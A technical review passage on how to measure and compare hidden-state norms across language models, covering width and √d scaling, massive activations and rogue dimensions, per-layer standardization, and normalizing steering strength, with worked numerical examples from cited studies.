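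Other tests check whether the best learning rate for a narrow model also works for a wide one. In *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026), the best rate at width 128 was close to the best at widths up to 1,024, and the loss differed by at most 0.8 percent. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* cites earlier tests on transformers with up to 10 billion parameters, and a first formal proof from 2026 that covers only linear networks. These results are indirect evidence about activations, because a learning rate could transfer for some other reason.

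Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found such a reason. They followed how much each weight update changed a layer's output, relative to the output's current size:

relative change in output = alignment ratio × relative change in weights

The alignment ratio measures how closely a layer's weight update lines up with the layer's inputs, relative to how closely the existing weights do. Under μP's assumptions, it grows as the square root of the layer's input width, so wider models need smaller relative updates. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) notes that the original analysis applies near initialization, while the random starting weights still dominate.

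When Kosson and colleagues trained LLaMA-style models, the ratio soon fell to about 1 in both narrow and wide networks. After that, the smaller updates that μP prescribes changed the wide network's features too slowly. The learning rate transferred well only with a form of weight decay that counteracted μP's scaling later in training.

Kosson and colleagues found that the assumptions behind μP fail over most of a training run. This is a serious problem for the usual explanation of why μP works, but a smaller one for the √d correction, because they measured relative changes, which can be equal in two models whose activations differ greatly in size. Since the assumptions fail, researchers have to measure the coordinate sizes of a finished model.

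### The case of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL come from the same developer and share an architecture, so they should be a good case for the correction. In Heimersheim and Turner's plots, the standard deviation of the coordinates in GPT-2 small rises from about 2 after the first block to nearly 16 after the last, while the L2 norm in GPT-2 XL rises from about 30 to over 200. Their software shifts the weights so that the mean of each hidden state is zero, which makes the standard deviation equal to the RMS. The table converts these values, which are approximate because they were read from plots.

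| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Width d | 768 | 1,600 |
| √d | 27.7 | 40 |
| L2 norm after the first block | 55 | 30 |
| RMS after the first block | 2 | 0.75 |
| Final L2 norm | 440 | over 200 |
| Final RMS | 16 | over 5 |

If coordinate size did not depend on the model, GPT-2 XL would end with the same RMS as the narrower model, 16, and an L2 norm of 640. Its actual L2 norm is about a third of that. The narrower model's L2 norm is roughly twice GPT-2 XL's, and dividing each norm by √d increases the ratio to roughly three.

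Different handling of the first position could have produced part of this gap. The XL averages exclude that position, but it is unclear whether the plot for GPT-2 small does. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, had to treat the first position and end-of-text tokens separately because their standard deviation in GPT-2 small tends to be much larger. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, found that the first token's norm in GPT-2 Medium, the next model up, is typically close to ten times that of the others.

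Suppose the average for GPT-2 small included each prompt's first token, with ten times the usual standard deviation. In a 10-token prompt, that token would raise the average by a factor of 1.9, so the other tokens would have a standard deviation of about 8.4, still well above 5. The prompts would have to be only about four tokens long for the other tokens' standard deviation to be 5. Padding tokens, which are also outliers, could add to the distortion.

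There is also evidence that the threefold gap is real and unlikely to come from different token handling. When Heimersheim and Turner later measured many models together, they recovered the earlier GPT-2 small results after allowing for the factor of √d, and their averaged plots exclude the first position.

After the first block, the RMS of GPT-2 small's residual stream is already about 2.7 times that of GPT-2 XL's. From there, the RMS grows by a factor of 8 in the small model and about 7 in the large one, although the large model has four times as many layers. Most of the final gap is therefore already present after the first block.

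### What else sets the scale

The embedding table sets the starting scale of the activations, and the argument about weighted sums doesn't apply to it. Looking up a token selects one vector from the table instead of adding up d inputs, which is why Yang and colleagues treat language-model embeddings as a special case. If a developer initializes the entries with variance 1/d, every embedding has a length of about 1 at any width. Dividing these lengths by √d would then create a difference between widths, with an RMS of about 0.026 at width 1,536 and 0.011 at width 8,192.

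Some developers rescale the embeddings, which can change the starting RMS even when the width stays the same. Li and colleagues tested an embedding normalization that set the starting norm to √d, raising the starting RMS from about 0.04 to 1 at the same width.

Google's Gemma models multiply each embedding by √d, where d is the model's width. For Gemma-2-2B, which has a width of 2,304, the multiplier is 48. The RMS of the result still depends on the values in the embedding table, whereas normalization would set it to 1. If two models had table entries of the same typical size but one were four times as wide, the wider model's embeddings would have twice the RMS after the multiplication.

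In a Pre-norm model, the overall scale of the residual stream is partly arbitrary. If the model has a separate output matrix, multiplying its embeddings and everything its sub-layers add to the stream by 10 makes every hidden state ten times as long, but the normalization layers divide the factor out before each sub-layer and before the output. The model's predictions stay the same, apart from the effect of the tiny constant in the normalization formula. Two models of equal width can therefore compute the same function with RMS values of 1 and 10, and dividing by √d cannot remove the difference because d is the same for both.

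Training can change a model's activation sizes without changing its width or having much effect on its performance. Baroni and colleagues gradually replaced GPT-2 Medium's normalization layers with linear functions while fine-tuning it. The first token's norm rises to about 3,600 in the original model, but stayed between about 300 and 500 at every layer in the modified one. The modified model's validation loss was 2.76, against 2.74 for a model fine-tuned with its normalization layers in place.

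Weight decay and the learning rate also affect activation norms. According to Kosson and colleagues, training with the AdamW optimizer brings the typical size of a weight towards √(η/λ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. Quadrupling λ would therefore halve the typical weight, but the activations need not halve as well, because learned gains can compensate. Norms can also differ with depth, because the residual stream of a deeper model receives more updates and so has more opportunity to grow.

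Dividing an activation vector's L2 norm by √d gives its root mean square (RMS), the typical size of a coordinate. RMS values of 16 in GPT-2 small and 5 in GPT-2 XL are therefore in the same unit, but the difference between them may reflect embeddings or training settings and is weak evidence of how strongly either model responds to a prompt.

### Width and random cosines

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their L2 norms, so it ranges from −1 to 1 and is unaffected by the vectors' lengths. It still depends on width, because two random directions tend to be closer to perpendicular in a space with more dimensions.

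In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random vector of length 1 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. If the fixed direction is the first axis, the cosine is the random vector's first coordinate. By symmetry, that coordinate averages 0, and its square averages 1/d because the squares of all d coordinates add up to 1. Kosson and colleagues use the same relation for the alignment between random initial weights and a layer's inputs.

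| | d = 1,536 | d = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a random cosine | 0.026 | 0.011 |
| A cosine of 0.05, in standard deviations | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Chance of a random cosine at least this large, in either direction | about 5 percent | about 6 in a million |

Suppose a researcher finds a cosine of 0.05 between a hidden state and some direction of interest in both models. The direction accounts for 0.25 percent of the squared norm (0.05²) in each case, but the result is much stronger evidence of alignment in the wider model. About one in 20 random comparisons in the narrower model would produce a cosine that far from zero, while in the wider model it would be extremely unlikely by chance.

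Multiplying the cosine by √d puts both results in units of this random spread. But hidden states do not point in random directions. If they vary mainly along 100 directions of similar importance, the cosines between unrelated states have a spread of about 0.1 at any width, so a value of 0.05 would be unremarkable in either model. The researcher then needs to measure a baseline on unrelated inputs in each model.

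## Large outlier coordinates and special tokens

The RMS of a hidden state describes a typical coordinate only if no coordinate is far larger than the rest. In most trained language models, a few coordinates are far larger. At some tokens, one coordinate is thousands of times as large as the typical one, so it almost entirely determines the RMS.

### Two kinds of outlier

The hidden states of a prompt at one layer form a grid with one row per token and one column per coordinate. A massive activation is a single cell with an extremely large value, usually in the first token's row, while a rogue dimension is a column with large values in many rows. Averaging over tokens can hide this difference. Suppose coordinate A is 8,000 at the first of 100 tokens and 1 at the other 99, while coordinate B is 80 at every token. Their mean absolute values are about 81 and 80, but their medians are 1 and 80.

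William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel named rogue dimensions in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021). They found that one coordinate in GPT-2's final layer accounted for about 76 percent of the expected cosine similarity between two random tokens. Mingjie Sun and colleagues named the other kind of outlier, massive activations, in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). They call an activation massive if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median.

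Later papers use the names loosely. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) treats rogue dimensions and massive activations as one phenomenon. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes them, but its second category, "channel-wise outliers", comes mainly from the gains of the normalization layers. These outliers appear in the normalized copy of a hidden state and need not be large in the residual stream. Checking which tokens and which reading point a paper used is safer than relying on its terms.

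The 2024 thresholds also don't suit every model. McClendon and colleagues note that smaller models show the same pattern at lower values, so they set no threshold and take the largest coordinate. To test whether the leading coordinates stand apart from the rest, they sort the coordinates by size and find the largest ratio between neighbours. A ratio near 1 indicates a continuum. In Pythia-410m, the ratio rose from near 1 to about 17 during training. In the small models that McClendon and colleagues trained themselves, for far fewer steps, the coordinate sizes remained a continuum.

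### How massive activations arise and persist

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* traces the massive activation in Qwen3-4B to layer 7. Before that layer, the first token's hidden state is about as large as the others. At layer 7, more of the first token's hidden state lies along the high-gain coordinates of the normalization before the MLP, so the normalized output has a larger norm for the first token than for other tokens. The MLP amplifies this difference and adds to the hidden state a vector concentrated in a few coordinates. The first token's largest values grow several hundredfold in this layer.

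Later updates to the residual stream are small by comparison, so the result persists and the first token's norm stays nearly constant through the middle layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* also found that the first token's hidden state pointed in almost the same direction across inputs from different tasks. Qwen3-4B has no special start token, so this similarity is not simply due to every prompt beginning with the same token.

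Raman and colleagues likewise found that massive activations first appear in an early MLP, in models from the Llama, GPT-2 and Qwen families. The last one or two layers then produce values of similar size and opposite sign in the same coordinates. In Llama 3.1-8B, coordinate 788 of the first token receives about −300.5 early in the network and +299.75 in the last layer. The first token's norm can therefore rise sharply at one layer, stay level for most of the network and fall sharply at the end, regardless of the prompt's content.

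The size of a massive activation also depends on training. McClendon and colleagues continued a training run from a point near the peak, with and without weight decay. The median absolute coordinate kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11 percent at a constant learning rate and by 18 percent under a decreasing one. The massive activation was noisier, and at a constant learning rate it levelled off instead of falling. When they varied the strength of weight decay, λ, the peak size of the massive activation scaled roughly as 1/√λ, as the typical size of a weight does under AdamW. Two models can therefore have different first-token norms because their developers chose different weight decay or stopped training at different points.

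Training may favour such large values because they reduce the gradients that reach the first token. Gradients are the signals that training uses to adjust the weights, and they accumulate at the first token because many later tokens attend to it. A normalization layer divides the gradient passing back through it by the RMS of its input, so a larger RMS means a smaller gradient. McClendon and colleagues tested this by removing large coordinates one at a time. The gradient's norm times the token's RMS stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, as expected under this explanation. However, removing the largest coordinate changed the RMS by only about 5 percent, so the reduction in that test came from many coordinates together.

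### How large they get

Raman and colleagues averaged the two largest first-token values in the early layers over 100 text samples. The last column of the table gives the L2 norm that these two coordinates alone would produce.

| Model | Two largest values | L2 norm from these two |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | −300.5 and −274.8 | 407 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | −328.3 and −303.3 | 447 |
| Llama 2-13B | −1,211 and −708 | 1,403 |
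| Qwen2.5-7B | −9,057 and −5,757 | 10,732 |

The norm for Qwen2.5-7B is about 26 times that for Llama 3.1-8B. Since the norm grows only with √d, width could explain this ratio only if Qwen were nearly 700 times as wide as Llama.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, measured hidden states at selected words in full sentences. They found maxima of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. The Llama figure is about a tenth of what Raman and colleagues found in Llama 3.1-8B, probably mostly because the two studies measured different tokens. Llama's tokenizer normally puts a special start token before the text, so measuring only at words misses the massive activation at that token. In a model without a start token, the first word of a sentence can be in the first position. The difference between the Qwen and Llama maxima may therefore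 partly reflect whether the sample included the first position, in addition to any real difference between the models.

### What one coordinate does to the statistics

Suppose a hidden state has 1,536 coordinates, the width of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and one coordinate is 8,000 while the other 1,535 are 1. Its squared norm is 64,001,535, so its RMS is √(64,001,535/1,536), or about 204, although the typical coordinate is 1. The table shows how changes to this vector affect five statistics. Top-5% energy is the share of the squared norm held by the largest 5 percent of coordinates.

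| Statistic | Original | Ordinary coordinates doubled | Outlier raised by 1 percent | Outlier dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,080 | 39 |
| RMS | 204.1 | 204.1 | 206.2 | 1 |
| Mean absolute value | 6.2 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 1 |
| Median absolute value | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Top-5% energy | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 | 0.05 |

Doubling every ordinary coordinate raises the RMS by less than 0.01 percent, while a 1 percent increase in the outlier raises it by 1 percent. A researcher using RMS to look for changes in the model's internal state could therefore miss a change in 1,535 coordinates and report a small fluctuation in one. Top-5% energy stays at nearly 1 through both changes, so it would suggest an extremely concentrated state although the energy outside the outlier is spread evenly.

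Outliers also distort measures of how many dimensions a set of hidden states occupies. Li and Subramani used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, explaining 90 percent of the variance took 835 directions in the first layer, one in the middle layer and 452 in the last. In Llama 3.1-8B, the middle layer needed 2,051. Simple classifiers could still read grammatical features such as tense and number from the Qwen model's middle layers with high accuracy, so the count of one direction overstates how much the model had compressed its representation there.

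A few extreme values can cause such a collapse. Suppose 1 percent of the sampled tokens have a value of 8,000 in one coordinate and the rest have 0. That coordinate's variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 8,000², or about 634,000. If each of the other 1,535 coordinates has a variance of 1, the outlier coordinate accounts for 99.8 percent of the total, however much information the others hold. In Li and Subramani's measurements, the collapse coincided with unusually large outlier coordinates.

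### The negation study in Gemma

In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models represent negation the same way in different languages. They wrote pairs of sentences in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese that differed only in a word such as "not". For each language, they subtracted the hidden state of the positive sentence from that of the negative one and averaged the differences over 150 pairs to get a "negation direction". They then compared these directions by cosine similarity.

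In each of three Gemma 3 models, one coordinate was far larger than the others. The table shows that coordinate's share of the directions' squared norm, and the average cosine between languages before and after Nguyen and colleagues set the coordinate to zero.

| Model | Share of squared norm, by language | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.2 to 52.7 percent | 0.540 | 0.642 |
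| Gemma 3 4B | 85.5 to 92.6 percent | 0.960 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.9 to 93.2 percent | 0.965 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.1 to 3.8 percent | 0.679 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0 to 1.3 percent | 0.667 | 0.668 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.1 to 1.9 percent | 0.658 | 0.657 |

Without the correction, the two larger Gemma models seem to represent negation almost identically in all four languages, and far more consistently than Qwen or Llama. With the correction, the apparent difference between model families disappears, and all six models fall between 0.64 and 0.68.

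A short formula explains why the cosine fell in two Gemma models and rose in the third. If one coordinate has the same sign in two vectors and holds shares p and q of their squared norms, then

cosine = √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) · c

where c is the cosine of the remaining coordinates. With p = q = 0.89 and c = 0.643, the result is 0.96, the raw value for Gemma 3 4B. With p = 0.527 and q = 0.002, the extreme shares in Gemma 3 1B, and c = 0.642, it is only 0.47. An outlier inflates the cosine when it dominates both vectors and lowers it when it dominates one, so the direction of the error is not predictable without looking at the shares.

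These coordinates cannot have been perfectly constant, because a constant value would have cancelled in the subtraction. If a coordinate near 8,000 differs by 1 percent between the two sentences of a pair, the subtraction leaves about 80, which can exceed everything else in the difference.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether the large coordinate, which supplied most of the raw similarity, also mattered for negation. Adding a negation direction to a model's hidden states while it translates can insert a "not" into the translation, and subtracting the direction can remove one. They zeroed the large coordinate, rescaled the direction to its original length and repeated the experiment. This had almost no effect on the success rate, which changed in each Gemma model by less than 1 percentage point on average and by at most 4.

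### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token, as Heimersheim and Turner did for GPT2-XL. If the model starts every prompt with a special token, this removes most massive activations without losing any text. Otherwise, it discards a real word. Adler and colleagues avoid this by placing a start token before every input. GPT-2 has no dedicated start token, so they use its end-of-text token. The remedy fails if the large values appear elsewhere. McClendon and colleagues found that their position varied with the random seed used in training, and delimiters such as full stops can have them too. Checking the norm of every token first is safer than assuming the large values are at position zero. Leaving out the first token also doesn't remove rogue dimensions, which are large at the remaining tokens as well.

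Removing coordinates deals with rogue dimensions but requires a rule for choosing which coordinates to remove. Adler and colleagues average the hidden states of each frequent token over its occurrences and compute every coordinate's RMS across these averages. They select a coordinate if, at any layer, its RMS exceeds 15 times that layer's median. They selected 10 of 768 coordinates in GPT-2, 25 of 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, 14 of 4,096 in Llama 3.1-8B and 53 of 5,120 in Qwen3-14B. This rule is much more inclusive than the 2024 definition of a massive activation. For example, a coordinate of size 60 among others of size 1 passes the 15-fold test but not that definition's thresholds of 100 and 1,000.

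Adler and colleagues "pin" the selected coordinates, fixing them at their average value over a body of text instead of setting them to zero. The choice matters if the altered vector goes back into the network. In the 1,536-coordinate example, the next normalization layer divides by 204, so each ordinary coordinate enters the next sub-layer as about 0.005 before the gain. If the outlier were set to zero, the layer would divide by about 1, and the same coordinates would enter 204 times as large. Pinning the outlier near 8,000 keeps the divisor and the scale of the other coordinates unchanged.

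Medians and trimmed means can be computed without a list of outlier coordinates. In the example, the median absolute coordinate is 1, and so is the RMS after trimming the largest 1 percent of coordinates. But a fixed trimming percentage can be too small. One percent of GPT-2's width is 7 or 8 coordinates, fewer than the 10 that Adler and colleagues selected. Researchers also have to say whether they take the median over coordinates, which limits the effect of a few large columns of the grid, or over tokens, which limits the effect of a few large rows. A rogue dimension would still inflate a median of token norms, because it lengthens every token's state. Trimming is unsuitable for measuring how concentrated a state is, because it removes the coordinates in which the concentration might lie.

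Per-coordinate scaling divides each coordinate by its spread across inputs, so that a large coordinate counts no more than a small one. Adler and colleagues measured how much of the variation in hidden states depends on which token the state belongs to, with and without this scaling. At the input to GPT-2's first block, scaling raised the share from 0.40 to 0.90, because a few rogue dimensions had obscured the differences between tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, scaling lowered the share, for example from 0.52 to 0.32 at one early layer, because the high-variance coordinates themselves distinguished tokens and scaling them down removed information. A coordinate's size alone is therefore a poor guide to whether it obscures differences between tokens.

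### The case against removing them

The objection to all these remedies is that the outliers have a function, so a hidden state without them is not the state the model computes with. An attention head's weights must add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. Many heads put the surplus weight on the first token, which is called an attention sink. In Adler and colleagues' measurements, the first position received 40 percent of all attention in GPT-2, 49 percent in Qwen3-14B and 65 percent in two Llama 3 models. According to McClendon and colleagues' summary of the 2024 paper, massive activations serve as built-in biases for attention, and they don't form in models that have explicit bias parameters for this purpose.

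The effect of removing massive activations varies with the model and the point of removal. Raman and colleagues replaced them with average values at two successive points in the MLP and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. In Llama 3.1-8B, perplexity rose from 6.94 to 7.03 with replacement at the earlier point and to about 21,000 at the later one. In Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 6.52 to 6.54 and to about 71,000, respectively. Neither replacement did much harm to GPT-2. However, replacement at the earlier point raised the perplexity of Llama 3.2-3B on a web-text dataset from 10.8 to 14.4.

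These results are hard to reconcile. Raman and colleagues report that the earlier replacement also prevents massive activations downstream. If so, most of these models can do nearly as well without them, and the collapse after the later replacement must have some other cause. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* provides similar evidence on a smaller scale. Masking some high-gain coordinates at the attention input weakened the attention sink in Qwen3-4B without eliminating it, and slightly raised the model's average benchmark score. Neither experiment shows that the outliers do nothing in an unmodified model.

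The objection is strongest when the statistic is meant to describe what the next layer receives, because the outlier sets the divisor in the normalization layer. It is weaker when a researcher removes coordinates only from a saved copy of the state after the model has run, because this does not affect the model's behaviour. The statistic then measures the size of the state without the listed coordinates rather than the size of the whole state. Both measurements are legitimate, and a paper can report the statistic with and without the correction, along with the removal rule, the coordinates it selected and their share of the squared norm.

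Adler and colleagues' results for Qwen3-14B show why it helps to report scores both with and without pinning. They predicted each token's average hidden state from the model's average attention patterns, and compared this with a cruder method that used a single averaged pattern. The score was the cosine between predicted and true states, after subtracting the overall mean. Their method scored 0.816 without pinning and 0.826 with it, while the cruder method scored 0.114 and 0.622. Their method scored higher both times, but most of its lead without pinning came from the cruder method's errors in a few rogue dimensions, which the normalization layers then spread to every other coordinate.

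## Standardizing a statistic within each layer

Leaving out the first token or a few oversized coordinates reduces the effect of outliers on the norm, but the norm still grows with depth, so a value of 60 can be ordinary at one layer and extreme at another. Per-layer standardization expresses each value relative to the statistic's typical value and spread at that layer. The researcher measures these by running a reference set of inputs through the model, then compares other inputs with them.

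### Four operations

In the table, s is a scalar statistic at one layer, such as a prompt's L2 norm. Its mean and standard deviation over the reference set are m and σ. For a whole hidden state x, the vector μ holds the reference mean of each coordinate, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of coordinate i. The covariance matrix Σ also records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. The researcher estimates all these quantities separately at each layer.

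| Operation | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Division by the layer's mean | s / m | How large is the value compared with a typical one at this layer? |
| z-score of the statistic | (s − m) / σ | How far is it from typical, compared with the usual variation between inputs? |
| z-score of every coordinate | (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ | Which coordinates are unusual, and by how much? |
| Whitening (Mahalanobis distance) | √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)) | How unusual is the whole vector, given which coordinates normally vary together? |

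When s is the norm, m can also serve as the unit for other vectors at the layer, such as an MLP's output.

Scoring every coordinate gives d z-scores. Their L2 norm is a single number, which Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, call a diagonal Mahalanobis distance because it uses only the diagonal of Σ. Their monitor for flagging unusual inputs applies three of the four operations in sequence. It z-scores every coordinate of the change from one layer to the next and computes the norm of those scores. Because that norm varies in scale across layers, the monitor z-scores it within each layer, then whitens the resulting list of layer scores to get one number per input.

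Whitening differs from coordinate-by-coordinate scoring when coordinates are correlated. Suppose two coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The states (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same diagonal distance, about 1.41, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47. The Mahalanobis distance is larger for (1, −1) because the two coordinates usually rise and fall together.

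Some papers leave out the square root and use the squared distance. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova et al., 2025) averages squared distances over the tokens of an answer, which gives extreme tokens more weight. For two tokens at distances 1 and 5, the mean distance is 3 and the mean squared distance is 13.

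### One shift in three units

Suppose a researcher measures the L2 norm on ordinary prompts, which form the reference set, and on a group of hard prompts.

| | Layer 5 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference mean | 50 | 240 |
| Reference standard deviation | 5 | 48 |
| Mean for hard prompts | 55 | 264 |
| Raw change | 5 | 24 |
| Relative change | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Standardized change | 1.0 | 0.5 |

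The change is larger at layer 40 in raw units, equal in relative units, and larger at layer 5 in standardized units. All three results are correct because each measures something different. The standardized change measures how well the norm separates hard prompts from ordinary ones. If the norms in both groups are normally distributed with the reference standard deviation, a randomly chosen hard prompt has a larger norm than a randomly chosen ordinary one 76 percent of the time at layer 5 and 64 percent at layer 40.

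A simple identity links the last two rows:

standardized change = relative change / (σ/m)

The ratio σ/m is 10 percent at layer 5 and 20 percent at layer 40, so equal relative changes give unequal standardized changes. If σ/m were the same at every layer, relative and standardized changes would rank the layers identically. A researcher can check this ratio first to see whether the choice of measure matters.

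A standardized change is an effect size, while its statistical significance also depends on the number of prompts. If the reference mean is treated as exact, the average over 25 hard prompts has a standard error of σ/5, which is 1 at layer 5 and 9.6 at layer 40. The shifts are then 5 and 2.5 standard errors from zero. With 400 prompts they would be 20 and 10 standard errors, but the standardized changes would still be 1.0 and 0.5.

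### Why relative size matters to the next block

The argument for using relative size is that a Pre-norm block receives a normalized hidden state. If a vector v is added to a hidden state h, RMSNorm without a gain turns the sum into √d · (h + v) / ‖h + v‖. The part that comes from v has length √d · ‖v‖ / ‖h + v‖, which depends on the size of v relative to the whole state, h + v.

Suppose an MLP adds an output of norm 5 to a stream of norm 100, and the stream's norm then grows by 5 percent per layer. The output's norm is at first 5 percent of the stream's. After 30 layers the stream's norm is about 432 (100 × 1.05³⁰), and the output's is about 1.2 percent of that. If the output is perpendicular to the rest of the stream, it turns the stream by about 2.9 degrees at first and by about 0.7 degrees 30 layers later. A later block therefore receives much less of the output, even though its raw size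 hasn't changed.

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes the same difficulty for the layer that writes to the stream. The layer receives only a normalized copy of the stream, so training can match the size of its output to the stream only on average. The output is relatively too small at tokens whose states have unusually large norms and too large at tokens whose states have small ones. Dividing by the layer's mean norm therefore misstates the output's relative size at these tokens, and the token's own norm is the better denominator.

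*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) applies the relative measure to Llama 3.1 70B, reporting the norm of each layer's contribution (the difference between successive hidden states) relative to the residual stream. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) extends the idea to effective rank, a measure of how many directions a set of vectors occupies, and divides each sub-layer's change in rank by the rank before the update. At the layer where the representation is most compressed, attention raised the rank by an average of 5.4 percent and the MLP lowered it by 6.6 percent. Each sub-layer's effect had the same sign in all six combinations of two models and three datasets.

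A vector's effect depends on more than its relative size. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves that when a vector αv is added to the stream, the later blocks' combined response stays within a fixed limit however large α becomes, because each block normalizes its input. Raising the relative size from 10 to 20 can therefore change that response very little. The effect also depends on direction, since a linear map can amplify some directions more than others. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) notes that a component's share of a hidden state can therefore differ from its share of what the next stage computes. In its measurements, differences between parts of speech made up a larger share of the structure after the final conversion to token scores than in the last hidden layer.

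*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) studies a Qwen and a Falcon model that combine attention with other ways of mixing information between tokens. It compares the normalized change that each layer makes to the hidden state with the accuracy lost on two question-answering benchmarks when a component is removed. Larger changes went with larger losses in Qwen and, more weakly, in Falcon. One Qwen layer had a normalized change of 1.98, far above all the others, and a single outlier like this can strongly influence a correlation. The relative size of a layer's change is therefore a partial guide to what the layer contributes, and removing components remains the better test.

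### Steering strength relative to the norm

Steering means adding a vector to a model's hidden states to change its output, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their negation directions. A coefficient α sets how much of the vector to add. A raw coefficient of 5 is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the lengths of the vector and the hidden states.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, handles the two dependencies separately. Within each layer, Raj rescales the vectors for different behaviours to a common length k, so that one coefficient adds the same amount for each behaviour. The relative strength is then

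η = |α| · k / r

where r is the average norm of unsteered hidden states at that layer, estimated from separate calibration data. With k = 12 and α = 1.5, the added vector has a norm of 18. Its relative strength is 0.3 at a layer where r is 60 and 0.075 where r is 240. Raj chose coefficients in raw units and reported η beside them, so readers can compare the strengths across layers and across the four models tested.

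Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, state all their steering strengths relative to the layer's average norm over a large dataset. They steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with vectors for emotion concepts while it chose between pairs of activities. At a strength of 0.5, the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' preference rating by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. They applied each vector across several middle layers, so repeating the experiment requires knowing the layers as well as the strength.

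*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses each token's own norm instead of the layer average:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂

where v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. The difference shows at unusual tokens. Suppose a layer's mean norm is 240 and one token has a norm of 8,000. At a strength of 0.5, scaling by the layer's mean adds a vector of norm 120 to that token, which is 1.5 percent of its state. Scaling by the token's own norm adds one of 4,000. The choice hardly matters if all norms at the layer are similar, but with massive activations it can decide whether steering affects the first token at all.

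Relative strength explains some failures of fixed coefficients. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that large coefficients reduced Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on a knowledge benchmark when applied in early layers, and that steering generally worked better in later layers. The model's activation norm grows with depth, so a fixed coefficient is larger relative to the activations in early layers.

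*Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a failure in the opposite direction. In a model with 2 billion parameters, steering that worked at layer 22 produced incoherent text at layer 24. The norm rose from about 75 at layer 22 to 188 at layer 24, and the paper attributes the failure to the same coefficients producing a push about 2.5 times as strong. This explanation holds only if the coefficients multiply the norm, because a vector of fixed length would have become relatively weaker as the norm rose. In that case, the same relative strength had different effects at the two layers.

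The same relative strength can also have different effects in different models. *The Geometry of Yes*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong, scaled a steering vector by the residual norm about two-thirds of the way through Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B. It varied the strength from −0.5 to 0.5 in Qwen but only from −0.2 to 0.2 in Gemma, the range in which it found steering stable. Outlier coordinates could be part of the reason. If a single coordinate supplies much of Gemma's norm, a vector with 20 percent of that norm can be large compared with the rest of the state.

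*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered a vision-language model with the difference between average hidden states for emotional and neutral examples, and set one unit of steering equal to the norm of that difference instead of the residual norm. In the three layers it used, the differences had norms of 33 to 59, while the hidden states had norms of about 244 to 391. One unit of residual norm would therefore have been roughly seven times as large as any difference in the data, and the paper predicted that steering by that much would produce degenerate text.

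The disagreement is more about units than method, since a strength of 0.14 in units of the residual norm would add nearly the same vector. The contrast unit makes it easier to compare the added vector with naturally occurring differences, and the residual norm with what the next block receives. Reporting both lengths lets readers convert between them.

### Results with and without standardization

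Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, examined whether larger models are easier to steer. They steered Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris, using raw vectors and coefficients at a fixed layer, and measured the probability of the target word. The effect grew steadily with model size. But the raw vector's length ranged from 12 to 27 percent of the residual norm, with no clear relation to size, so the steering strength differed between models.

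When Wu and colleagues scaled the steering vector to the residual norm and chose the layer and strength using separate concepts, steering still worked in every model, but the increase in its effect with model size was no longer statistically significant. The estimated slope was 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so a moderate increase is still possible.

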